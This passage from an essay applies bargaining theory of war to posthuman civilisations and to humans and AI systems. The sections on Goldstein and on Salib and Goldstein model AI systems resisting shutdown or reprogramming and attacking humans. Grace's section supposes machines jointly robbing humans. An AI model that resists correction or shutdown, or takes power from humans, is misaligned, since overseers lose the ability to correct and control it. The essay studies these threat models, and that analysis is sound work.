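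B might convince A by showing its weapons or its plans, but this could make B easier to defeat. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once, partly because it had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. Japan was willing to compromise, but the Russians would not have believed its claims about the quality of its army, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

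B may also hide how much it is willing to lose. A civilisation of digital minds with backup copies around several stars might think little of losing a fleet, or it might regard every destroyed copy as a death. When A would win with probability 0.6, B accepts a share of 30 if it values its losses from war at 10, but holds out for 40 if it values them at zero. A could know exactly how many ships B has and still not know how much B minds losing them. On this view, B's values therefore matter mainly because A does not know them.

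According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, a coin toss does decide whether there is war, because A makes the same offer either way and war follows only if B happens to be strong. Such a theory can explain what makes wars more likely, but it may never predict which disputes will end in one.

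Hidden information is also better at explaining why wars start than why they last. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years of fighting, the two sides usually know a good deal about each other. Uncertainty about what Hitler wanted doesn't explain why Britain went to war in 1939 either. Britain had become more confident that it knew, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not see "any way of accommodating him". Powell thinks such wars need another explanation, and he looks for it in promises that the parties cannot make binding.

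### Promises that are not binding

Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. They would gain by agreeing to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

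Two posthuman civilisations could face the same problem if surprise attacks are effective. Suppose A and B are dividing planets worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so no division of the planets could satisfy both. If both attacked at once and A won with probability 0.6, war would be worth only 50 to A and 30 to B. Both would prefer a division of 60 to 40, but each would gain by breaking it with a surprise attack.

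Fearon thinks an advantage this large is rare. European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first mattered a great deal, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller advantage makes agreement harder without ruling it out. If A's chance of winning was 0.65 when it struck first and 0.55 when B did, any division that gave A between 55 and 65 would hold. With no advantage to striking first, the range would be 50 to 70.

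A concession can also make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a believable promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell finds that wars over such concessions, surprise attacks and attacks on growing rivals all have the same cause. A large and rapid change in power gives one side a reason to break the agreement.

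In Torres's account, species fight because they cannot tell what their neighbours intend, but Fearon argues that states may fight even if they understand each other perfectly. If so, better translation and more contact would remove only some of the causes of war between posthumans.

### Prizes that cannot be shared

Suppose the two civilisations both want the wreck of the ship that carried their common ancestors. One worships it and the other wants to take it apart to study it, so half the wreck would be no use to either. They could still settle the matter with a payment or a lottery. Fearon reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting.

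If the wreck is worth 100 and A would win a war with probability 0.6, the two could hold a lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of getting it. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 for war. However, if A loses the lottery, it has nothing and could still expect 50 from fighting, so the lottery works only if the loser has to accept the result.

Powell argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war, because there is always some lottery that both sides prefer to fighting. The obstacle is that they cannot commit to honouring the result. Fearon had counted indivisibility as a third explanation, though a less convincing one. Clifton agrees with Powell that a lottery can fail because the loser would break their word, but adds that some parties may have no way to hold one at all. Two civilisations might be in that position if each suspected the other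 of rigging the draw, although they could perhaps base the draw on the flicker of a distant star that neither controls.

### Incompatible demands

Two civilisations can also fight because both have committed themselves too firmly. Suppose each sends a robot fleet to the third star, with orders the fleet cannot change about the smallest share to accept. A's fleet insists on either 65 or 55, and B's on either 45 or 35. The fleets fight if their demands add up to more than 100, and otherwise split anything left over equally.

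| | B insists on 45 | B insists on 35 |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 65 | War: A 50, B 30 | A 65, B 35 |
| A insists on 55 | A 55, B 45 | A 60, B 40 |

Neither side knows the other's orders when it launches its fleet. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B will make the smaller demand, A can expect an average of 60.5 from insisting on 65, but only 58.5 from insisting on 55. If B thinks A is equally likely to make the smaller demand, B can expect 40.5 from insisting on 45 and 38.5 from insisting on 35. Both therefore make the larger demand, and the fleets fight. They fight because each side guessed wrong about what the other would demand, even though neither hid its strength or broke a promise.

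Fearon's list leaves out such cases because he assumes that rational states will find a good settlement if one exists and they could keep to it. Clifton assumes only that each party does what seems best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Being able to make firm commitments does not solve this problem, since a party may have to commit before it knows what the others have done. Interstellar distances would make that common, because each fleet might be years into its journey before the other parties learned of its orders.

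### Whether the list is complete

Clifton believes that the list covers every way rational agents can end up in costly conflict, apart from a few implausible cases. The argument relies on a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. The theorem applies to parties that know everything relevant about each other, can draw lots together, and can make binding promises that depend on what the others promise. An outcome is efficient if nobody could improve on it without making someone else worse off. These parties can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, and they can do so in such a way that none gains by changing course.

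If no such peaceful outcome exists, the parties must lack something the theorem requires. They have secrets, cannot make the promises, or cannot draw lots. If one does exist and they fight anyway, they may have guessed wrong about each other's choices, as the two fleets did, or settled into a worse pattern that neither can escape alone. Clifton adds the more far-fetched possibility that a party refuses every deal because it fears that others punish anyone willing to make one.

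The argument assumes that each agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses the option with the best average outcome, weighting how much it wants each outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is. The argument also applies only when some deal would be better for every agent than war, which excludes agents so spiteful or unforgiving that no deal could be better for them.

Powell describes how a state may go to war because it decides that guarding against a rival forever would be a greater burden than fighting to remove the threat. Clifton's list already includes this case, because neither state would need guards if the two could make binding promises not to attack. Wars that benefit rulers but harm their soldiers are harder to fit, because the list treats each side as a single agent. They fit if the rulers and the soldiers count as separate parties who cannot make a binding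 deal with each other.

The fear Torres describes can be explained in two ways. If some neighbours are hostile and the rest cannot prove that they are not, the problem is hidden information. But two peaceful civilisations may also attack only because each expects the other to. Clifton considers it unlikely that rational agents would settle into this pattern if a better one were available, and Fearon thinks they could easily escape it by talking. That seems too optimistic for species that may hardly understand each other's languages.

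A more serious problem arises if two minds draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that A would win, B is 80 per cent sure that B would win, and each knows what the other thinks. War seems worth 80 to A and 70 to B, so no division of 100 will satisfy both. They have no secrets to share, and both might be able to keep their promises. Clifton's definition of rationality allows this, because each agent can use its own probabilities.

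The two might still agree to run a simulated war and accept its result. A would expect 90 and B would expect 80, which is better for both than a real war. If they could not agree, Clifton could say they had failed either to find a procedure both trusted or to commit to its result. But minds that weigh evidence differently may also disagree about whether the simulation is accurate. The claim to completeness is therefore most convincing for minds that reason alike, and less so for the very different minds posthumans might have.

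### How unlike minds make bargains fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and artificial agents. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. He thinks the usual causes of failed deals would be especially strong between these systems and humans.

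One cause of failed bargains is disagreement about who would win. Test results for AI systems don't show how likely those systems would be to win a war, and even their designers don't fully understand how they work. Biological and chemical weapons might be useless against them, and there would be no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Goldstein recognises that these points show only that the outcome would be hard to predict. If both sides were equally unsure and gave the same odds, they could still find a deal.

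He therefore gives three reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree. AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from humans. Humans may be overconfident, because many doubt that machines could ever be independent agents and so will not take the possibility of losing seriously. Each side may also bluff, and bluffs could be more effective when so little is known about AI capabilities.

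The first of these reasons applies to any posthumans whose minds work differently. Even if a species estimated the odds just as its neighbours did, the neighbours might not know how much it minded losing. In the earlier example, A would have made a safe offer if the gap between a strong B and a weak B had been small. An unfamiliar mind can widen that gap and so make war more likely, even if its goals are no more opposed to A's than a familiar neighbour's are.

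Goldstein also worries that AI systems will become more capable over time, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves. Humans would then doubt that the AI systems would keep today's bargain once they had the power to demand a better one. Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems, while letting them improve themselves without limit would weaken humans. Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions is especially difficult.

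He also expects the two sides to lack shared conventions. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out. If several people must all pick the same positive number, for instance, they tend to choose 1. Similar conventions help limit wars. Armies may stop at a shoreline or refrain from using gas because each expects the other to do the same.

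In Goldstein's numerical example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. But AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in exchange for the safety of their own, and the AI systems' data centres may be inside human cities. This would make it harder for either side to know where the other will stop.

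This argument is stronger evidence that a war would be terrible than that it would happen. If both sides expect an unlimited war, they expect higher costs, which in Fearon's model make more deals acceptable to both. In the example of hidden strength, A stopped taking the risk once war cost each side more than 20. The lack of conventions could still cause a war if the two sides also misread each other's limits in peacetime.

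To prevent failed bargains, Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. He proposes publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of computers, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. He would also like AI systems to analyse evidence as humans do, which could help the two sides agree on the odds of winning even if they wanted different things. But he suggests elsewhere that a variety of AI designs might stop AI systems from uniting against humans. These aims conflict, because the more varied the designs are, the more of them will reason in ways that humans find hard to predict.

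### Agents that do not reason perfectly

One objection is that real agents do not calculate like the ones in these examples. People go to war out of pride or anger, and they misjudge their chances. Posthumans might have different weaknesses, but we cannot assume they would have none.

Fearon accepts much of this. If leaders were fully rational, an enemy's unexpected refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning, since the enemy might know something they don't. He knows of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis. He therefore concedes that ordinary limits on reasoning may explain disagreements about military strength better than secret information does.

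He replies that we cannot tell how much irrationality contributes to war until we know what rational parties would have done. If two proud rulers fight over a planet they could have divided, we can use the model to identify the deal they missed, then ask whether pride or something else made them miss it. Clifton also thinks that very capable AI systems may be much better than humans at proving what they know and keeping their word. But AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they have those abilities.

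The reply defends the method well, but it does not show that Fearon's causes account for most wars. The objection also does not imply that better reasoning would bring peace. A knew the odds and made no mistake when it offered B 10 instead of 50, yet it still accepted an even chance of war.

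## The view that law and trade can replace shared values

A shopkeeper and a customer may disagree about God, politics and what makes life worth living. Each could gain by cheating the other, yet most sales go through without trouble. The economist Robin Hanson thinks peace with very different beings could work the same way. Contracts, courts and treaties help people make promises that others can believe, and Fearon traces many wars to the lack of such promises. Hanson concludes that humans should worry more about which laws future minds will obey than about what those minds value.

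### Peace among strangers

Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for neighbours with useful skills, low prices and little risk of robbery, rather than consult surveys of the inhabitants' values. He thinks people should judge future robots in the same way, provided that the robots get what they want mainly through trade. Once robots are far more capable than humans, the decision becomes more like choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

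In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson describes three reasons for fearing intelligent machines, all of which apply equally to foreigners. One is an inherited fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, and it was probably safest to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. Hanson thinks this explains the fear of robots but doesn't justify it, because people have since learned to live peacefully with others who look, talk and act differently.

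Another fear is that richer newcomers will outbid everyone else. For scarce goods such as sea views, though, this problem is worse when the newcomers have the same tastes as the people already there. Hanson thinks modest savings could support many descendants even in a much richer world, as long as property rights stay secure.

The last fear is of war and theft, which Hanson accepts could still happen. But he argues that the methods that have reduced both over the past few centuries depend on commitments and on monitoring important acts, and very little on empathy or similarity.

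Law and trade do require some similarity between the parties. Hanson says that they must be able to translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect. Two species with opposite tastes could meet these conditions, but some of the species Torres imagines might not, because their languages are almost impossible for others to learn.

Hanson advises that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include members of both groups. He also recommends settling disputes between the groups through institutions the same as, or similar to, those each group uses internally. If robots rely on the same courts as humans to protect them from other robots, they cannot wreck those courts without losing that protection.

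### How differences create gains

Suppose two civilisations, A and B, each hold half of each of two regions of space. A values the whole near region at 3 and the whole far region at 1, and B values them the other way round. If they keep both regions split, each has a total value of 2 (half of 3 plus half of 1). If A takes all of the near region and B takes all of the far one, each has 3. If B had also valued the near region at 3 and the far one at 1, the same swap would have left B with only 1, and B would have refused it. The gain comes from the difference in their values, though it also depends on neither minding what the other does with its region.

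Differences in ability also create gains from trade, even if one party is better at everything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her 500 dollars in lost work. An accountant would need a full hour but charge only 300 dollars, so the lawyer saves 200 dollars by hiring the accountant.

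Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the same idea to a struggle over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. In his example, the two movements are racing to control an AI that will let the winner decide what happens. Each has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

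The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik suggests that each side might value such a compromise at about 60. Neither side needs to sympathize with the other's cause. He accepts that the terms would depend on power, so a movement with little chance of winning the race could expect little from the compromise.

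In a 2009 Econlib post, a colleague of Hanson's called it wishful thinking to suppose that every side can expect more from compromise than from conflict. The colleague asked whether some parties might be especially good at fighting, and noted that a fight needs only one willing combatant. Fearon's model answers the first point, because the bargaining range shifts in favour of a stronger fighter but does not disappear. The second is stronger, because a party that enjoys fighting, or doubts that the other will keep a deal, may not want a compromise on any terms.

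### Trading across moral disagreements

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *moral trade* for trade made possible by differences in moral views. In an example from his paper *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria cares most about the suffering of farm animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither would have done their part alone, but both think the agreement makes the world better.

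Moral trade can work even between people who want opposite things. For example, Rebecca might plan to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, while Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so if both like the charity Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead.

The deal can still work if both sides are somewhat overconfident. If Rebecca and Christopher each think their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each will see the two donations as worth a net 500 dollars to their own cause. Both should still accept if they consider a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign.

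Rebecca and Christopher need a cause they both support, so this trade depends partly on shared values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a similar gain for larger groups. Suppose ten people each have one unit of money. Each values spending it on private pleasures at 1, and every unit anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.3. Acting alone, each prefers the private pleasures. If all ten agree to fund the cause, each gets a value of 3 instead of 1. Forethought tentatively concludes that spreading power widely would be good for the future, because it leaves more room for such agreements.

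Moral trade is still rare. In the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to swap votes with voters in other states. In 2012 the website Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 over questions about its legality. Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust.

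### Trust, and threats that look like offers

Victoria needs to know that Paul has really stopped eating meat. Ord calls this *factual trust*, and suggests that they could inspect each other's receipts, or leave money with a third party and forfeit it if caught cheating. If Paul would gain the equivalent of 500 dollars by cheating and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, a deposit of more than 5,000 dollars would give him a reason to be honest.

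Some moral views also make a partner easier to trust. A person who believes that breaking promises is always wrong will keep a deal that nobody can enforce. Someone no more selfish, who judges acts only by their consequences, may think it right to break the deal if nobody will find out.

Victoria also needs to know that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this *counterfactual trust* and thinks contract law cannot help provide it. Receipts cannot show what Paul would have done without the deal, and he may not know himself.

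This problem makes it hard to tell an offer from a threat. Suppose B plans to mine a moon that A reveres. B would gain 2 from mining it and A would lose 10, so both are better off if A pays B 5 to leave the moon alone. Now suppose B would lose 1 by mining the moon, but announces the plan because it knows A will pay. A sees the same announcement and the same price in both cases. The payment compensates B for giving something up in the first case, but in the second it rewards B for making a threat, and A would have been better off if B had never thought of trading.

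The nearest case Ord discusses is a man who starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord thinks such behaviour could waste much of the value of moral trade but would be unlikely to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they saw that the offers did more harm than good. This reply is weaker for A and its moon, because paying may be A's best choice each time, even though a reputation for paying attracts more threats. A could decide to pay B only to drop plans that B would have carried out if A did not exist. A would not need to share B's values to do this, but it would need to know what B wants.

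### Deals that enforce themselves

Two parties can also keep a bargain without courts. If they expect to deal with each other again, each may stay honest to protect the profits of later deals.

In a simple model of a sale, each side gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If the sale happens once, both cheat. If they meet repeatedly, each may stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. In that case, a party that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the current round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

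The result depends on how much weight each party gives to the next round compared with this one. At a weight of one half, the next round counts for a half, the one after for a quarter, and so on, so all the later rounds together count for as much as one round now. The future loss is therefore 2, which cancels the gain from cheating. At any greater weight, each party does better by being honest.

Let *T* be the payoff from cheating an honest partner, *R* the reward when both are honest and *P* the payoff when both cheat. Honesty sustains itself if the weight is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), whatever the parties' reasons for wanting the goods. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If mutual cheating paid 2 instead of 1, losing the relationship would matter less, and the required weight would rise to two thirds.

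A party gives the next round less weight if it is impatient or thinks the relationship may end. Distance also reduces the weight. Between stars 20 light-years apart, each round lasts at least 40 years, because news of a betrayal and the response to it each take at least 20 years to travel. A civilisation that values each year 1 per cent less than the one before gives the next round a weight of about 0.67, which is enough for it to cooperate. At 2 per cent a year, the weight is about 0.45, and the civilisation cheats.

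The parties must also be able to detect cheating, and they must not know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would cheat in that round, so neither would have a reason to be honest in the round before, and so on back to the start. Repeated dealings can keep traders honest, but they can't restrain Fearon's gunslingers, because a victim has to survive to withdraw its cooperation.

### Contract rights for artificial agents

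Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein try to connect the two problems by asking whether the profits of many small trades could make an all-out attack unattractive. Their model covers the same kind of AI systems as Goldstein's work on war, and it starts from current law.

AI systems are property, so their owners may switch them off or reprogram them. A company has a reason to do this even if a system's goals partly match its own, because a replacement's goals might match better. The system, like almost anything with goals, has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein use "attack" for anything either side does to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals, including an ordinary shutdown.

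| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. The abstract of an earlier draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* predicted that humans and AIs "will be trapped" in this dilemma. The 2026 version says only that this is likely, and acknowledges that other payoffs would produce a different game.

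One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting humans make them work. In the model, this right might give obedient AIs 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and leave humans with 3,500. But a small change in the numbers can make this impossible. If a successful surprise attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, but less than 999 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every improvement in the AIs' treatment leaves humans with less.

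Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should have rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already do. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary sales, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without property rights, the AI's owner could confiscate the computing time, and without a right to sue for harm, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms.

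In the model, a sale without a contract has the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 used above. With a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay ends up with 2 instead of 5, because a court makes the buyer pay the price and some costs. Honesty brings 3, so both sides keep the bargain. Regular partners might be honest without a court if they give the next sale a weight of at least a half. Contracts matter more between strangers who may never deal with each other again.

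Each sale gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 sales, each has gained more than 5,000, the most an attack could have brought. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides then have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

They understate how patient an agent must be for the conclusion to hold. They leave out the lower weight that an agent may give to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more sales were needed. But if each sale counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade beats an attack worth 5,000 only if each sale counts for more than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before.

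This is less demanding than it sounds if sales are frequent. With one sale a day, an agent needs to value next year only about 80 per cent as much as this year. With one sale a year, almost any impatience would make attack more attractive than trade. For an agent that values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, trade has to bring in at least 250 a year, or 5 per cent of what it could seize. Only future trade can deter an attack, since an attacker may be able to keep what it has already earned from trade.

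Trade also doesn't stop a side from attacking out of fear. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose each side must decide at the start whether to attack or trade, and peaceful trade would be worth 6,000 to each. A side then attacks if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. If trade were worth 10,000, it would attack only if it thought the chance of the other attacking was above five in six. More profitable trade makes both sides less likely to attack out of fear, but each still needs some reason to believe that the other sees the profits too.

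Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has reduced violence among humans. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite.

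Some of these links may arise because people trade more with those they already get on with. The trial avoids this problem, but it measured votes, not violence. All the subjects were human, and people may come to like those they trade with, so the evidence cannot show how well trade would restrain a mind that felt no such liking.

### Why the strong might keep the law

A law protects humans only if those strong enough to break it choose not to. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson responds to readers who feared that robots would agree to exterminate humans. Hanson points out, as Bostrom did with tall and short people, that today's workers could kill retirees and take their property, but don't. He thinks they refrain partly because such an attack is hard to organise, and partly because those who join in may become the next victims.

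Suppose ten groups each own 9 units of wealth, and nine of them rob the tenth. The robbery destroys half of the victim's wealth, so each robber gains 0.5. If the robbers then turn on one of their own, chosen at random, each has a one in nine chance of losing everything. Each of the nine loses an average of about 0.53 from this second robbery, after counting what the other eight would seize. A group that expects the first robbery to lead to a second therefore has a slight reason to oppose both.

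A group is even harder to rob when it is well integrated, because its members would hear of the plan early, suggest other victims and have friends among the robbers. Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. His argument, like Bostrom's, is therefore weakest for civilisations around different stars. Tomasik suggests that settlers could include a balance of factions in every distant region, so that each faction could keep the others in check locally. That would help if the factions agreed to it before they left and their descendants did not drift apart or drive one another out.

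Katja Grace, who has written several replies to Hanson, explains law as a promise by a large group to side with anyone whom a stronger party tries to dominate, so that a bully faces a group stronger than itself. To overthrow the law, conspirators have to recruit most of those with power before anyone reports them. Grace thinks this would deter even agents with no human kindness, and so finds Hanson's position more plausible than she first did.

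But she points out that the protection lasts only while breaking the law would hurt the strong. An agent more powerful than everyone else combined has nobody to fear. Even if many powerful agents restrain one another, they may agree to rob the weak if an obvious line separates the two groups. In the example of the ten groups, the robbers held back because any of them might be next. If the victims were the only humans and all the robbers were machines, the robbers might safely assume that the robbery would end there. Hanson's comparison with retirees also fails here, because workers expect to grow old, but robots don't expect to become human.

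Grace adds that nobody knows how much of today's peace comes from law and how much from kindness. Most people would not rob a powerless minority even if they could safely. She suggests looking at how societies treat criminals and hated minorities, for whom many people feel little sympathy. These groups often suffer badly, but she suspects they would suffer much more without law. She says she has not studied the question extensively, so her suspicion is weak support for relying on law alone.

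### What shared values would add

Grace also thinks that, in principle, a partner who shares one's values would be far better than a trading partner, who helps only in return for something. She compares buying from the world economy with living in one where everyone's dearest wish was to please you. The difference would matter most to people with nothing to sell.

She nevertheless agrees with Hanson that law deserves more attention, unless a single AI quickly becomes powerful enough to control everything. Most people will have no say in what values a new mind receives and would struggle to check them afterwards. They can more easily check whether it obeys a simple rule. People already treat large companies this way, relying on laws against polluting rivers instead of trying to find out whether a paint manufacturer cares about clean water.

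Agents might also respect the law for reasons other than profit or fear. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), whose title refers to the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the danger from AI as largely a more intense version of an old political problem, the balance of power between agents with different values. He thinks people should draw on the liberal traditions developed for this problem, including tolerance and respect for boundaries, in how they treat agents whose values differ from their own. For example, a neighbour who loves making paperclips does not endanger others if he uses only his own wire.

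An agent that respected boundaries for their own sake would leave the weak alone even if it would lose nothing by robbing them. Neither trade nor the fear of punishment can ensure this. But such respect is itself a value, so humans who wanted this protection from much stronger beings would need those beings to share it, though not to share human tastes or ideas of a good life.

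## The view that lasting peace needs one authority or merged values

Grace doubted that law would protect the weak once the strong had nobody to fear. Some writers think any agreement between independent powers has a similar weakness. One side may outgrow the other and break the treaty, or a few settlers who ignore it may outbreed everyone who keeps it. They see two ways to make peace last. An authority that nobody can challenge could keep order among beings who want different things, or the parties could combine their goals and stop being rivals.

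### What counts as a single authority

A *singleton*, as Bostrom describes it, would prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

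A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that did little except prevent violence. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton. If the code requires its followers to favour one another, and enough agents follow it, the rest may find it in their interest to join. In an earlier mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds.

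This definition is so broad that it almost guarantees a singleton would keep the peace, at least against any war that threatened its rule. Many governments with police and armies have had civil wars, so by this definition they were not singletons even within their own borders. It is much harder to say whether anyone could build a singleton, especially across different stars, where signals take years to arrive, and whether living under it would be better than the wars it prevented.

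Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might make central control harder. The trend is weak evidence about distant colonies, because it comes from one planet, where no army was ever more than a few years' travel from its enemy.

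### Competition that nobody chose

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition could ruin the future even if nobody fought. Beings who put everything into making more of their own kind will spread faster than those who live well, spending time and resources on things such as friendship, humour and play. Humans evolved to enjoy play when it did their ancestors little harm and may have helped them. Among digital minds, selection might favour those that only work, and perhaps even those with no conscious experience.

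A small, lasting difference in growth can let one group overtake a much larger one. Suppose one group of settlers holds 99 per cent of all resources and spends a little on living well, so it grows by 0.9 per cent a year. The other group holds 1 per cent and grows by 1 per cent a year. The second group overtakes the first after about 4,600 years, without attacking anyone or breaking any promise. A singleton could prevent this by changing which groups succeed, in this case by taxing away only a tenth of the second group's growth.

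Bostrom also cites a model by Hanson of a race to colonise space. In the model, the colonists who get furthest spend almost everything they find on travelling faster, which uses up resources that could have supported good lives.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Agriculture, for example, arose in this way. Assadi thinks a world government could in principle stop these competitive pressures, but so could strong coordination among many powers, or military technology that greatly favours the defender.

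Bostrom could reply that coordination strong enough to control evolution would itself be a singleton, but that reply would not apply to strong defences. If the slower settlers could hold their territory against any attack, the faster ones would get most of the empty space but could not displace them. Nobody knows whether defenders will have such an advantage, as Torres and Ćirković's disagreement showed, and even if they do, each group would still have to stop the same competition among its own members.

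### Groups of copies with the same values

Competition might also favour unity. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers *emulations*, software copies of human brains that can do almost any mental work. He calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Such a group could save an emulation when it was most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that feared deletion would try to escape. If emulations were cheap to copy, competition would drive wages down to the cost of running them, and even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

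Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other with a surprise attack, although retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who value their own lives would see those deaths as a disaster. A superorganism could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace the dead with copies, so it would consider the deaths no worse than its routine deletion of copies.

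Shared values within a group do not bring peace with other groups. In Fearon's model, a superorganism's indifference to its losses narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Some would remain as long as the other side minded its own losses, but a neighbour would have good reason to fear an opponent that retaliation could not deter.

Shulman proposes that rival superorganisms police one another with joint teams. Each team would contain copies from every member group, and any copy could raise the alarm if it found a treaty breach. Inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home. Many superorganisms could form a singleton by extending this system. Shulman expects them to want one before they spread through space, because unrestrained competition would push them all into risky changes to their own minds.

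In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat more easily, but doubts that this would work on the scale of a civilisation. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty is strong in small units, such as teams, and much weaker in nations. The parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values could be expensive. If every worker has to be a fresh copy of one mind, the group also loses what its specialists have learned unless their skills can be combined in that mind, which may not be easy.

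Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. Farmers have always had to live on what their land produced, and those who farmed badly lost out to others. In the same way, an emulation could agree before its creation to live only as long as it could pay for its computer. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to protect against theft by copies of other minds.

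This answers Shulman's argument about output well, but his argument about war less well. A contract might persuade some copies to die in battle, but leaders who valued their own lives would still hesitate before an attack likely to kill them. If even one large superorganism did not hesitate, its neighbours could not rely on trade alone.

### Merging goals instead of dividing the prize

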